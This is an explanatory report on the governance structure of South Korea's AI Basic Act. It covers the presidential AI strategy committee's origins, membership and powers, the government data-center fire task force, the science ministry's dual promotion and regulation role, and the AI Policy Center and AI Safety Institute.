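# The National AI Committee and the Governance Structure of South Korea's AI Basic Act

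## What does the AI Basic Act set up, and how did it come about?

The AI Basic Act, South Korea's general statute on artificial intelligence, came into force on 22 January 2026. It organizes government support for the AI industry and places fairly light duties on companies whose systems could do serious harm or whose output people could mistake for real. Its full name is the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, and English sources call it both the "Basic Act" and the "Framework Act". The Korean term literally means "basic act", according to the translator's note to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), but "framework act" is the preferred translation in Korea's own legal translation guidelines.

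The president chairs a national AI committee that deliberates and decides on policy for the whole government. The minister of science and ICT (information and communications technology) draws up a national AI master plan every three years. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) does most of the executive work, including funding programs and investigating companies. The government gets advice and research from an AI Policy Center, which supports the master plan, and an AI Safety Institute, which studies risks and ways to test for them. Regulators of personal data, communications and competition keep authority over their own fields. For that reason, the law firm overview *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, by DLA Piper, finds no single supervisory authority under the Act, though it describes the MSIT minister as having overall responsibility for enforcement.

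Most of this arrangement is older than the Act. The committee had operated under a presidential decree for about 16 months before the Act gave it a statutory basis.

### From advisory council to presidential committee

The committee grew out of a public-private AI strategy council that could only advise. MSIT launched the council on 4 April 2024, co-chaired by Lee Jong-ho, then the science minister, and Yeom Jae-ho, the president of Taejae University. Its 32 members included 23 private experts and seven senior officials, according to Asia Business Daily's *Launch of Public-Private-Academic Joint 'AI Strategy Supreme Threat Council'* ("Threat" is a machine-translation error). The council proposed policies on infrastructure, research and AI ethics, and the government committed to turning its discussions into action plans. On 16 April, the council's legal subcommittee met for the first time,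 and MSIT urged the National Assembly to pass the pending AI bill, Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations* reported.

That same month President Yoon Suk Yeol announced that he would set up an AI committee under his direct supervision. The cabinet approved the decree establishing it, the Regulations on the Establishment and Operation of the National AI Commission, on 30 July 2024. According to Asia Business Daily's *"Steering AI Policy Direction" Establishment of 'National AI Committee'*, the decree allowed for up to 45 members, and MSIT described the new body as an upgrade of the April council. Yeom moved from the council to become vice chair. The new body differed in rank, as the president now chaired it and ten ministers and agency heads sat on it.

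Yoon launched the committee at its first meeting, on 26 September 2024, at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul, where the program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol eight years before. According to the Office of the President's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024), the new science minister, Yoo Sang-im, set out the direction of a national AI strategy, the head of the chipmaker SK Hynix presented the private sector's investment plans, and a vice minister of trade spoke about AI in industry. Yoon promised a national AI computing center, which the state and private investors would jointly fund, and a gradual reform of copyright and privacy rules.

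The first agenda item at the committee's third meeting, on 20 February 2025, was a plan to build up national AI capability by expanding computing infrastructure. The plan, 국가인공지능위원회's *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025), cites the shock of DeepSeek, the Chinese model that had upset the industry a few weeks earlier, and puts Korean models at least a year behind American ones. Its cover sheet shows that the minister of science and ICT submitted it for the committee to adopt by resolution. The Act would keep this division of labor, with MSIT writing plans and the committee deciding on them.

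### Four years in the National Assembly

The government had already put an AI law on its agenda in the National AI Strategy of December 2019, and the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) press release *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024) dates the first bill to July 2020. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), by the Seoul law professor Sangchul Park, gives the fullest account of what followed. MSIT gave the drafting to one of its agencies, the National Information Society Agency, and set up four successive task forces of lawyers and scholars between 2020 and 2023. Lawmakers then introduced the bills, as is usual in Korea. Ministries may submit bills themselves, but bills introduced for them by a member of the Assembly avoid the public notice and regulatory impact assessment required of government bills.

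Lawmakers introduced eleven such bills in the Assembly that sat from 2020 to 2024. A subcommittee approved a merged text on 14 February 2023, but it advanced no further. MSIT wanted the law to declare a principle of "allow first, regulate later". Civic groups objected strongly, the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting the clause, and the bill lapsed at the end of the term.

The next Assembly started over with 19 bills. *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a note on the vote by the law firm Shin & Kim, counts five from Yoon's party, twelve from the opposition and two from members of both. (Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* counts 20 bills in total, but the ministry and most others say 19.) On 26 November 2024 the Assembly's science committee merged the bills and unanimously approved the result, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the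 Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). By then the bill no longer contained the disputed principle, and it used the term "high-impact AI" instead of "high-risk AI".

A week later Yoon declared martial law, and on 14 December the Assembly impeached him. The bill still came before the Legislation and Judiciary Committee on 17 December, where members disagreed about its scope, copyright in AI data and an investigative power found only in the merged version. MSIT answered that later legislation could deal with these points, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*, and the committee's chairman similarly favoured passing the law first and amending it later. The full Assembly passed it on 26 December with overwhelming bipartisan support, according to Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. The government promulgated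 it on 21 January 2025 as Act No. 20676, to take effect on 22 January 2026.

Park thinks MSIT cared more about passing the Act quickly than about making it coherent, and that it combined industrial support and safeguards in one law so that business and civic groups would each have a reason to support it. He also sees the Act as part of a longer pattern of expansion. The half of MSIT that handles AI policy descends from the former telecommunications ministry, which had already extended its authority from the post to telephone carriers and then to internet platforms, and a law covering AI in every industry extended it further. Park is himself involved in the debate, having advised MSIT against the European model in 2021 and later chaired a group that drafted amendments to the Act, and part of his evidence is what officials have implied to him informally. Still, his reading would explain why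 the Act sets out a presidential committee near its front but leaves nearly all the daily powers with one ministry.

### What the Act contains

Chapter 2 of the Act, Articles 6 to 12, sets out the governance structure. The titles below come from the official English version (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026), which includes the latest amendments.

| Article | Title | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
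| 6 | Formulation of AI master plans | The MSIT minister draws up a national AI plan every three years, after consulting other ministries and local governments. |
| 7 | Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy | The committee has its legal basis here, with the president as chair. |
| 8 | Functions of the Council | The committee deliberates and decides on the matters in this list. |
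| 9 | Exclusion of, challenge to, and recusal by member | Members stay out of decisions in which they have a personal stake. |
| 10 | Expert standing committees | Specialist panels handle the committee's work field by field. |
| 11 | AI Policy Center | A designated center supports the master plan and studies AI's effects. |
| 12 | AI Safety Institute | An institute analyses AI risks and develops methods of safety evaluation. |

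Articles 13 to 26 support industry through research money, technical standards, training data, data centers, AI clusters, and help for start-ups and small firms. Articles 27 to 36 set out companies' duties. A company must check in advance whether its system is high-impact AI, meaning AI that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as energy, health care, hiring and lending. If it is, the company needs a risk management plan, human oversight and records of these measures. Companies must tell users when a product runs on high-impact or generative AI, and must label what generative AI produces. Developers of the largest models, as measured by the computing power used to train them, must assess and reduce risks and report the results to MSIT. The Act does not ban any use of AI outright. MSIT can investigate suspected breaches and order a company to stop or correct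 them. Fines go up to 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars) for ignoring such an order, for failing to give users advance notice, or, in the case of larger foreign companies, for failing to appoint a representative in Korea. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reported on the eve of the Act's entry into force that fines are on hold for at least the first year.

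### Acts, enforcement decrees and free-standing decrees

An Act is a statute that the National Assembly passes. Once a bill reaches the government, the president has 15 days to send it back for another vote. Otherwise it becomes law, and only the Assembly can then change or repeal it.

An enforcement decree is a rule that the president and cabinet issue to fill in what an Act leaves open, such as the amount of computing power at which the duties for large models begin. It needs no vote in the Assembly, but it cannot contradict its Act. MSIT published a draft of the 2026 revision to the AI Basic Act's decree on 21 May and took comments until 19 June. Regulatory and legal reviews came next, followed by meetings of the vice ministers and the cabinet. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) sets out these steps.

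A free-standing presidential decree also comes from the president and cabinet, but it does not implement a particular Act on its subject. A decree of this kind created Yoon's committee in July 2024, when Korea had no AI statute. Because the committee was set up this way, a later cabinet could abolish it.

Lee Jae-myung, who became president in June 2025, had promised in his campaign to strengthen the committee and lead it in person. On 4 September 2025, his government issued a decree, without a vote in the Assembly, that replaced Yoon's committee with a larger National AI Strategy Committee with wider powers. The decree took effect the same day, as Shin & Kim's *'AI 컨트롤타워' 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025) notes.

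Since 22 January 2026, a president has needed a majority in the Assembly to abolish the committee or remove it from presidential control. The Act protects the committee's existence better than it protects the details of the surrounding law, however. Park argues that when MSIT drafted the first enforcement decree and its guidelines, it moved organizations that use AI systems in their own work from the group that owes duties to the group that receives protection, without amending the Act. If he is right, the ministry can do a good deal by decree that would seem to require an amendment.

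### The amendments

Lee's decree left the Act out of date before it took effect. Article 7 of the text promulgated in January 2025 still provided for a "National Artificial Intelligence Committee", the body that the cabinet had just replaced. A decree could not amend a statute, so correcting the article required an amending Act.

The Assembly has amended the law twice. The first amendment, Act No. 21065, is dated 1 October 2025, the day Lee's reorganization of the ministries took effect, and most likely updated the names of ministries to match. *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved* (Yoo, 2025) omits it and counts the next amendment as the first.

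The next amendment, Act No. 21311, made substantive changes. The Assembly passed it on 30 December 2025 (DLA Piper gives the 31st), and the government promulgated it on 20 January 2026, two days before the Basic Act took effect. It wrote the reorganized committee into Article 7 and neighboring articles, added a legal basis for AI research institutes, and strengthened support for people who have difficulty using AI. It did not change the penalties or the disputed duties for companies. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report from the think tank ITIF, had recommended in September 2025 that the Assembly narrow the definition of an AI system and fix other structural flaws. The Assembly has yet to do most of this.

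Act No. 21311 took effect in two stages. The parts that needed no further rules, including those on the new committee, applied from 22 January 2026, so the committee came into law under its new name and the old Article 7 never took effect. The parts that depended on details in a decree, such as the preference for AI products in public purchasing, took effect on 21 July 2026. The government amended the enforcement decree to supply those details on 20 July.

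## Who sits on the committee, and what can it decide?

The president chairs the committee, and private members hold a majority of its seats. Both rules were already in the Act that the Assembly passed in 2024. Shin & Kim explain the private majority as a way to let industry drive AI policy. The committee's English name is now the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, as used in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's (2026) translation of the amended Act.

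The committee's present membership dates from Lee's Presidential Decree No. 35735 of 4 September 2025, which the cabinet had approved two days earlier, according to MLex's *South Korea approves creation of reorganized, strengthened AI committee* (2025). The decree ended the terms of all serving members, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Decree No. 35735 establishing National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee*. Yoon's appointees had served less than one year of a two-year term, and Lee could now fill all their seats. The old committee's decisions stayed valid, and its secretariat, known as the support team, kept the same work and budget under the new name.

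The table compares the two committees. Most of it follows Shin & Kim's comparison. The details of the 2024 decree come from Asia Business Daily, and those about the 2025 secretary come from BABL AI's *South Korea Establishes National AI Strategy Committee*.

| | Yoon's committee (2024) | Lee's committee (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | Up to 45 | Up to 50 |
| Vice chairs | One, from the private members | Three, including a full-time one from the private sector |
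| Ministers and agency heads | Ten | 13 |
| Secretary | Senior presidential secretary for science and technology | Senior presidential secretary for AI |
| Council of officials | None | Council of chief AI officers |
| Matters for decision | Main AI policies, research and investment strategy, infrastructure, regulatory reform | The same, plus national vision and long-term strategy, coordination between ministries, and checks on results |

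The decree added the ministers of defense, health and welfare, environment, labor, and small business. These ministries mostly use AI or deal with its effects, whereas the 2024 committee leaned towards those that promote or regulate it. The full-time post probably matters more than the extra seats, because the committee's chair is the president and someone else has to run it day to day. Yoon's only vice chair, Yeom Jae-ho, was a university president when he was appointed.

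The council of chief AI officers connects the committee to the officials who carry out policy. Each ministry on the committee names a vice minister as its officer, and local governments name deputy mayors or officials of similar rank. The president picks the council's chair from the committee's members. Lee chose his senior secretary for AI, according to the summary of the master plan by the committee and the Ministry of Science and ICT, so the same aide serves as the committee's secretary and leads the vice ministers.

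The January 2026 amendment then gave the reorganized committee its basis in the Act. The amendment merged nine bills, according to MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025).

### Subcommittees and the steering committee

Article 10 lets the committee set up subcommittees, special committees and advisory groups. In September 2025 it had eight subcommittees. According to ITIF, they covered new technology and its infrastructure, the use of AI in industry, the use of AI in the public sector, data, society, defense and security, scientific talent, and international cooperation. A year later there were ten, along with two special committees. More than 150 private members attended the committee's anniversary meeting, according to Money Today's *One Year Since Inauguration of National AI Strategy Committee* (2026). That is three times the number of seats on the committee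 itself, so most of the outside experts evidently work in these smaller groups.

A steering committee meets every two weeks and handles the regular business. The science minister chaired its 18th meeting, on 14 May 2026, because the full-time vice chair had just resigned to run for the Assembly. According to Digital Today's *Bae Gyeong-hun to serve as full-time deputy chair*, the agenda included the master plan's first-quarter progress, planning support for new research projects in 2027, and the state of AI legislation. The full committee meets much less often. Under Yoon, it had met only three times after five months.

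### Decisions, recommendations and money

The committee's main power, usually translated from Korean as "deliberate and decide", is to examine proposals and adopt them by resolution. The matters it can decide include the master plan, strategies for research and investment, and the search for regulations that need improving. Lee's committee had four items at its first meeting, on 8 September 2025. According to ITIF, the committee led on the direction of the master plan and its own operating rules, while ministries led on a roadmap for the national AI computing center and draft guidelines for the Act's enforcement decree.

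The operative part of the resolution on the February 2025 computing plan is one sentence, which adopts the attached document. The cover sheet by 국가인공지능위원회 (the National AI Committee) gives the same date for the minister's submission and the committee's decision, so any bargaining between ministries must have happened earlier, in the meetings of officials and experts that prepare the agenda.

A resolution commits the ministries whose heads sit on the committee, but it does not change the law. Article 8 provides a slower route for that. The committee may recommend that a ministry or other state body change a law or system, or express an opinion to that effect. The body concerned must then draw up its own plan for the improvement, and any change still has to go through the ordinary steps in the cabinet or the Assembly.

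The committee has already used its influence in this way on the AI Basic Act. In item 34 of the master plan, it tells MSIT to take specific steps to amend the Act and its rules. Park traces the item to the subcommittee on global cooperation, then chaired by the computer scientist Alice Oh, who did much to shape it. Park, who also has a role in that subcommittee, says that a draft from the group he chaired at the Korean Association for AI and Law served as the prototype. So within months, a proposal by legal scholars became an instruction to the ministry that had sponsored the law, which Park calls a mandate. MSIT can prepare an amending bill, but it cannot promise that the Assembly will pass it.

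The committee can affect companies more directly through the Act's list of duties for high-impact AI. The list ends with a catch-all item covering other matters needed for safety and reliability "as deliberated and resolved by the committee", in the wording of Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*. The committee can therefore add to these duties without a new vote in the Assembly, but probably not alone, because Article 34 requires companies to carry out all these measures in accordance with a presidential decree, which MSIT drafts.

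The committee reviews budgets and advises on them. Each subcommittee helps review the government's AI budget, which rose from 3.3 trillion won in 2025 to 10.1 trillion won (nearly 7 billion US dollars) for 2026. According to Money Today, Ha Jung-woo, who became full-time vice chair in August 2026, counted planning and checking AI spending among the committee's main work in its first year. ITIF credits the committee with authority to allocate resources across government programs, but that seems too strong, because the government draws up the budget and the Assembly votes on it. The committee can influence the result by commenting on a draft, but it does not have the last word, as its handling of the data-center fire illustrates.

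### The data-center fire

On the evening of 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery sparked as a worker was moving batteries out of a fifth-floor server room at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, the state's main data center. The move was a safety measure to separate the batteries from the servers. The fire destroyed the room, and by the next morning all 709 government systems in the building were down. Restoring them all took 95 days. These figures come from the committee's own paper on the case, *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스·혁신 추진방향* (2026) (roughly, "Direction for AI government infrastructure governance and innovation"), whose annexes summarize who argued for what at each meeting.

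At a meeting of the disaster headquarters on 28 September, Lee ordered the committee to redesign the state's information management system fundamentally and report back to him. The committee was less than three weeks old. Its task force met two days later, led by Ha, then the senior presidential secretary for AI, and Jung Jae-woong, the head of the technology company Atto Research. Officials from the science, interior and finance ministries and the National Intelligence Service took part, along with private experts. The task force held seven full meetings, and its four working groups met another 15 times. It also brought the matter to the council of chief AI officers once.

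The task force dealt with funding first. On 18 October it examined the interior ministry's request for emergency funds and judged the amount reasonable, but added that the ministries whose systems had gone down would need help with their own recovery costs. Three days later the cabinet approved 152.1 billion won (about 100 million US dollars) from the reserve fund. On 11 November, apparently following the task force's advice, it approved a second payment of 26.1 billion won, including 6.5 billion won for ministries that could not cover the cost of recovery staff from their own budgets.

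In early November, the task force reviewed the interior ministry's request for extra money in the 2026 budget and found the request hard to reconcile with the reforms it was still drafting. The budget timetable did not allow a delay, so the request went ahead under the existing rules. The task force asked only that the ministry keep the spending flexible and balance private cloud services with the state's own centers.

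The sharpest disagreement was over who should run government computing. At the 12 November meeting, one member proposed a new digital government agency under the prime minister or the deputy prime minister for science. The agency would also take over information security from the intelligence service. The intelligence service replied that cloud security belonged with the national security bodies and that the task force should limit itself to general direction. The interior ministry, which stood to lose the most, wanted the government to review spending and security standards before moving functions between ministries. Ha suggested a national chief technology officer with a dedicated organization.

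The reform direction of 25 February 2026 provides for a joint unit of the ministries concerned, under the deputy prime minister for science, to check whether public systems are properly built and run. It creates no new agency and leaves the larger reorganization to a long-term plan. Disputes go to a meeting of science and technology ministers. The committee designed the reform, but continuing coordination went to the joint unit and the ministers' meeting.

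The interior ministry also kept to its position on how quickly systems must be restored after a failure. At a meeting on 29 January, it argued that the task force's targets suited private clouds but not the state's older systems, where somebody has to find a site, move the equipment and reconnect it. It proposed limits of 12 hours for essential public services and five days for important administrative systems. On 4 February, one expert objected that these were far too long by the standards of cloud computing. The final text gives ranges of 3 to 12 hours and one to five days, with the ministry's figures as the upper limits and a request that agencies restore systems faster where they can.

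In other respects the reform is substantial. The government plans to close the Daejeon center by 2030. Classified data will stay in public data centers, while sensitive and open data will move to private clouds. The plan provides for 134 backup arrangements in 2026, including 13 in which two sites run simultaneously so that one can immediately take over from the other. The paper ends with 17 tasks, each assigned to a responsible body and nearly all with a date. The interior ministry is solely responsible for ten and shares responsibility for another four. The intelligence service has two, the new joint unit has one, and the committee has none.

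### Is the committee too strong or too weak?

ITIF criticized the committee's regulatory role in September 2025, before the Act took effect. It supports a single national strategy and central direction of resources, but objects to Article 8, which it says lets a body without sector expertise dictate regulatory changes to ministries that have it, creating a "de facto master regulator". ITIF argues that the health ministry knows the risks of medical AI, the Financial Services Commission understands algorithmic trading, and the transport ministry is best placed to deal with self-driving cars. It expects central rules to be too rigid for safe products and too weak for dangerous ones. ITIF wants the Assembly to keep the committee's strategic role and remove its power over regulation.

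ITIF's concern has some merit, because Article 8 is not limited to subjects on which the committee has special knowledge. But a duty to produce a plan is much weaker than a duty to adopt a particular rule, and the data-center case suggests that a ministry can resist a reform within its own remit even when the president has ordered it. Item 34 is another difficulty for ITIF's proposal, because the committee used it to press MSIT to repair a law that ITIF also considers badly drafted. The scholars behind the item favored rules fitted to each context, which is close to what ITIF wants. Park argues that MSIT had preferred to rework the law through decrees and guidelines. Without the committee's power over regulation, the ministry would have faced less pressure to go back to the Assembly. The catch-all item on high-impact AI supports ITIF's concern better, because a committee resolution under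 it could add to the duties of companies in every sector.

The record of the fire gives more support to the opposite worry, that the committee cannot make ministries act. The committee had no funds to give, could not settle the quarrel between the interior ministry and the reformers, and handed over the follow-up. Shin & Kim expected the 2025 decree to turn an advisory body into a "control tower" with real responsibility for carrying out strategy. The new powers to coordinate ministries and check results do point that way, but they mostly let the committee ask questions and report the answers to the president. That can matter a lot when the president is interested. Lee's order brought four rival parts of the government into one task force within two days, which a recommendation under Article 8 probably could not have done. The committee's strength seems to depend less on the statute than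 on how far the president backs it with his own authority.

Another question is whom the private majority represents. Korean civic groups have fought hard over the Act, mainly for bans on some uses of AI and stronger protection for the people AI affects. Park lists four joint statements by the lawyers' group Minbyun, People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and their allies between 2023 and 2026. They deal with the bill, the Act, its subordinate rules and its entry into force, and their titles do not mention the committee. However, the groups' 2025 demand for genuine consultation on the subordinate rules could also apply to the committee, since the president picks its private members.

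The data-center task force is the clearest example of the problem. Its private experts included executives of Naver Cloud, KT Cloud, NHN Cloud, Samsung SDS and Okestro, which all sell cloud services, and it recommended private clouds as the default for everything except classified data. The advice may well be sound. The state data center had kept batteries beside its servers, and none of its systems had a second site running in parallel. The task force also heard that Britain and Singapore rely heavily on private clouds. But companies that stood to gain from the recommendation helped write it. Article 9 keeps committee members out of decisions in which they have a personal stake, but most of these experts were not committee members.

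Defenders of the arrangement can point out that "private" need not mean corporate. Asia Business Daily reported that the 2024 decree called for experts in technology, the economy, the humanities and society, and academics did much of the work behind Item 34. The task force also included a professor of information security and several people who had run public computer systems. Redesigning those systems would have been difficult without anyone who had built a large cloud. That is a good reason to hear the companies' evidence, but a weaker reason to give them seats on the group that drafts the recommendation.

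## What do the presidential office, the science ministry and the support centers do?

The full committee meets too rarely to run day-to-day policy. It met on 8 September 2025 and 25 February 2026, and then not until 6 November, according to 조 (2026), in *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*. Between meetings, the senior presidential secretary for AI, the minister of science and ICT, and the committee's standing vice chair do most of the work of steering policy. Of the three, only the minister has a ministry to carry out their decisions.

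### The secretary and the deputy prime minister

Lee created the post of senior presidential secretary for AI after he took office in June 2025. His first choice was Ha Jung-woo, who had run an AI center at Naver Cloud. Besides AI, the secretary advises the president on biotechnology, climate technology, energy and science policy in general, according to a ZDNet Korea article by 장 (2026), in *[종합] "李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*. The secretary runs no programs, so the post's influence depends on access to the president and on the two roles Lee attached to it, as the committee's secretary and chair of the council of chief AI officers.

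Lee's reorganization of the ministries on 1 October 2025 also made the science minister a deputy prime minister. The minister is Bae Kyung-hoon (also spelled Bae Gyeong-hun), who led LG's AI research institute before joining the government in July 2025. A deputy prime minister coordinates other ministers' work in a given field but does not control their budgets or staff.

Soon after gaining its new rank, MSIT launched six task forces on 30 September with about 40 private experts, according to Shin & Kim's *과기정통부, 「AI 핵심 프로젝트 TF」 발대식 개최* (2025). They covered scientific research, government, industry and start-ups, specialist training, infrastructure, and AI services for the public. The presidential committee, then three weeks old, already had subcommittees on several of these subjects.

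### The ministers' meeting and the state's chips

Bae coordinates policy mainly through a meeting of ministers on science and technology, which he chairs. It reviews, coordinates and decides policy on AI and other strategic technologies, and first met on 24 November 2025, according to Yoo (2025), in *South Korea launches ministerial council to accelerate AI push*. The ministers endorsed ten items, most of them about AI, including a plan to modernize defense with AI weapons and logistics. Some of the others, such as support for small businesses adopting AI, were already under way in individual ministries.

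By the end of March 2026, the ministers had met six times in little more than four months. The full presidential committee met once in the same period. The ministers' meeting also lacks the majority of private members that the Act requires on the committee.

At the sixth meeting, on 30 and 31 March, the ministers decided who would get some of the state's GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. The government had secured 10,000 of them, and 28 ministries and agencies had applied with 121 projects. Shin & Kim's *국가 인공지능 혁신의 마중물, 국가 인공지능 사업 52개 과제 선정* (2026) describes the selection. Experts and a screening panel assessed each project's strategic importance, its likely technical and social effects, and whether the state needed to lead it. A coordinating committee then reviewed the projects one by one, with expert interviews, before the ministers adopted the final list. It gave 2,832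 GPUs to 52 projects from 25 ministries and agencies. The firm's note lists seven of the main ones:

| Project | Responsible body | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving model for software-defined cars | Industry ministry | 304 |
| Foundation models (large models that others adapt) for particular industries | MSIT | 256 |
| Bringing start-ups' AI products to market | Small business ministry | 200 |
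| Weather and climate model | Meteorological agency | 128 |
| AI in basic medical care | Health ministry | 80 |
| AI in film, music and other content | Culture ministry | 64 |
| Forecasts for Arctic shipping | Oceans ministry | 64 |

These seven projects received 1,096 chips, which leaves the other 45 with fewer than 40 each on average.

MSIT planned to hand out the chips from April as each project started, and to lend idle ones to companies, universities and research institutes. It also said it would check every month how projects were using the chips, and take them back from any that fell behind or used them for something else. This gives MSIT influence over other ministries beyond its regulatory powers. The health ministry, for example, has its own budget and laws, but has to satisfy MSIT every month to keep its chips. MSIT also has to monitor its own use, because it competes for the same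 chips and its project received the second-largest share of the seven. The outside experts provide some protection against favoritism, and the industry ministry received a larger share than MSIT.

### MSIT's powers under the Act

MSIT drafts the enforcement decree. It finished a first version in September 2025, more than two months after its own deadline, and opened the formal draft to 40 days of public comment on 12 November.

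The decree specifies details that the Act leaves open, including how large an AI model must be for the safety duties to apply. MSIT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations over a model's entire training. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, so a model that falls between the two is subject to extra duties in Europe but not in Korea. The draft also limits MSIT's reach in fields with their own regulators. A company that takes equivalent measures under another law, such as the Digital Medical Products Act, does not have to repeat them under the AI Basic Act. MSIT added this rule after consulting the regulators of medicines, finance, nuclear safety and personal data, among others.

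A company that is unsure whether its system is high-impact AI can ask MSIT to decide. The draft gives the ministry 30 days, which it can extend once by another 30 days if it explains why in writing. Officials consider the field of use and how severe and frequent the risks to basic rights could be. MSIT settles the detailed criteria for each sector with the ministry responsible for that sector.

*AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that MSIT's support desk had received 461 online queries by September 2026, including 212 about transparency duties and 117 about what counts as high-impact AI. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told the newspaper that people can reasonably disagree about what a "significant impact" is. He wants the term defined in the Act or a binding decree, not in ministry notices. This would reduce MSIT's discretion, because the ministry can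 issue a notice without going to the cabinet.

MSIT officials investigating a suspected breach under Article 40 can demand data, visit the company and examine its records, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. The ministry can then order corrections, but the fines of up to 30 million won for ignoring an order are still suspended.

The earliest a fine could be imposed is late January 2027, when the first year of the grace period ends. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a July 2026 paper for the Stimson Center, Seungmin Helen Lee still treated a further extension as an open question. She doubts that even the full fine would matter much to a medium-sized or large company. By comparison, the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is 35 million euros.

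### Can one ministry both promote and regulate?

The science ministry can order a company to correct its AI product, but it also funds research, distributes chips and licenses AI research institutes. According to Shin & Kim, the 2026 revision of the decree also lets it add products to the list that public bodies must consider first when they buy. One could object that the ministry has little reason to be strict with companies whose success counts as its own.

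MSIT said in its release on the draft decree that it "focused on promoting rather than regulating", in view of trends abroad and the growth of the Korean industry. In the same release, Bae called the decree a cornerstone of Korea's position as one of the world's top three AI powers.

The ministry also plans to spend far more on AI development than on safety. The Electronic Times published figures from MSIT's 2027 budget plan that Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party member of the Assembly, had obtained (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). Of 9.43 trillion won, 6.149 trillion (about 4 billion US dollars) would go to models, computing and data, and 27.4 billion (about 18 million US dollars) to safety and trust. The first amount is 224 times the second, up from 36 times in 2024.

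The ratio somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because a single purchase of GPU servers accounts for 3.85 trillion won. Without it, the ratio falls to about 84 to 1. Hardware also inherently costs more than testing and ethics research. Safety spending would rise by 36 percent from only about 20 billion won in 2026, while spending on models and infrastructure would more than double.

MSIT replies that a new law should begin with no more regulation than necessary, which DigitalToday reported as the principle behind the decree when the Act took effect. Kim Kyeong-man, who heads the ministry's AI policy office, said the safety rules started from "the most basic level of global consensus", according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The ministry can also point to companies' lack of preparation as a reason to go slowly. In a December 2025 Startup Alliance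 survey cited by Seungmin Helen Lee, 98 percent of 101 Korean AI start-ups said they were not ready to comply.

The Personal Information Protection Commission regulates AI alongside MSIT, and it has shown that it is willing to act against a popular product. In February 2025, nearly a year before the AI Basic Act took effect, it suspended new downloads of the DeepSeek app over possible breaches of privacy law.

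That reply works best where another regulator oversees the same field, and less well for the duties on the largest models, where companies report to MSIT and no other body has a comparable role. ITIF proposes moving much of the work on high-impact AI away from MSIT, with each ministry setting measurable results for AI in its own field and the Korea Research Institute of Standards and Science designing the tests. ITIF's argument is about expertise, but the change would also separate some of the regulation from the ministry that promotes the industry. While the fines are on hold, it is hard to tell whether MSIT's two roles make it lenient with companies. Its response to the first serious breach after the grace period will be better evidence.

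### The AI Policy Center

Article 11 calls for a center to give technical support for the master plan and related policies. The center also studies AI's social, economic and cultural effects, forecasts trends and the need for new laws, and carries out other projects the state assigns. MSIT gave the role to one of its existing agencies, the National Information Society Agency (NIA).

NIA's designation as the center was already public when its president, Hwang Jong-seong, gave his New Year's address, according to DigitalToday, which described the new role as that of a "national AI think tank". However, Seungmin Helen Lee wrote in July 2026 that the government had yet to set up the center. The designation was easy to miss because the role went to an existing body rather than a new institute.

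For 2026, Hwang wanted NIA to help the country's 331 public institutions choose uses for AI that fit their goals, and to improve the security and safety guidelines they follow. He also promised more AI training for the public, with extra help for vulnerable groups, and more work with international organizations and developing countries.

NIA's responsibilities have since grown. According to *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (이, 2026), a further amendment to the Act, reported in October 2026, requires projects that build training data with government money to make the data available through AI Hub. NIA runs AI Hub, the state's library of training data.

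NIA is not independent of MSIT. It drafted the early versions of the AI bill for the ministry, and in late 2025 it posted the draft decree and guidelines on its website for public comment. This closeness helps NIA support the master plan, but it is more of a problem when NIA studies AI's effects on society, since unwelcome findings could reflect badly on a law it helped write.

### The AI Safety Institute

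MSIT opened the AI Safety Institute in November 2024, a month before the Assembly passed the Act. The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state-funded laboratory, hosted it. Article 12 later gave the safety institute a legal basis under MSIT. Its tasks are to analyze risks, develop standards and technology for safety evaluations, and cooperate with similar bodies abroad. Asia News Network reports that the institute will also oversee assessments of safety and trustworthiness.

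These tasks give the institute expertise but little power over companies. Developers of the largest models send their risk assessments to MSIT, which also decides whether to investigate. ITIF wants the Assembly to amend Article 12 so that the institute can test AI systems already in use in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish what it finds. Publication would make the institute considerably more independent, because MSIT could not quietly set aside a public finding.

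The institute's budget is probably modest too. MSIT's 27.4 billion won for safety and trust in 2027 has to cover safety evaluation, red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses), measures against deepfakes, and ethics work. If the institute is funded from this sum, it can receive only part of it.

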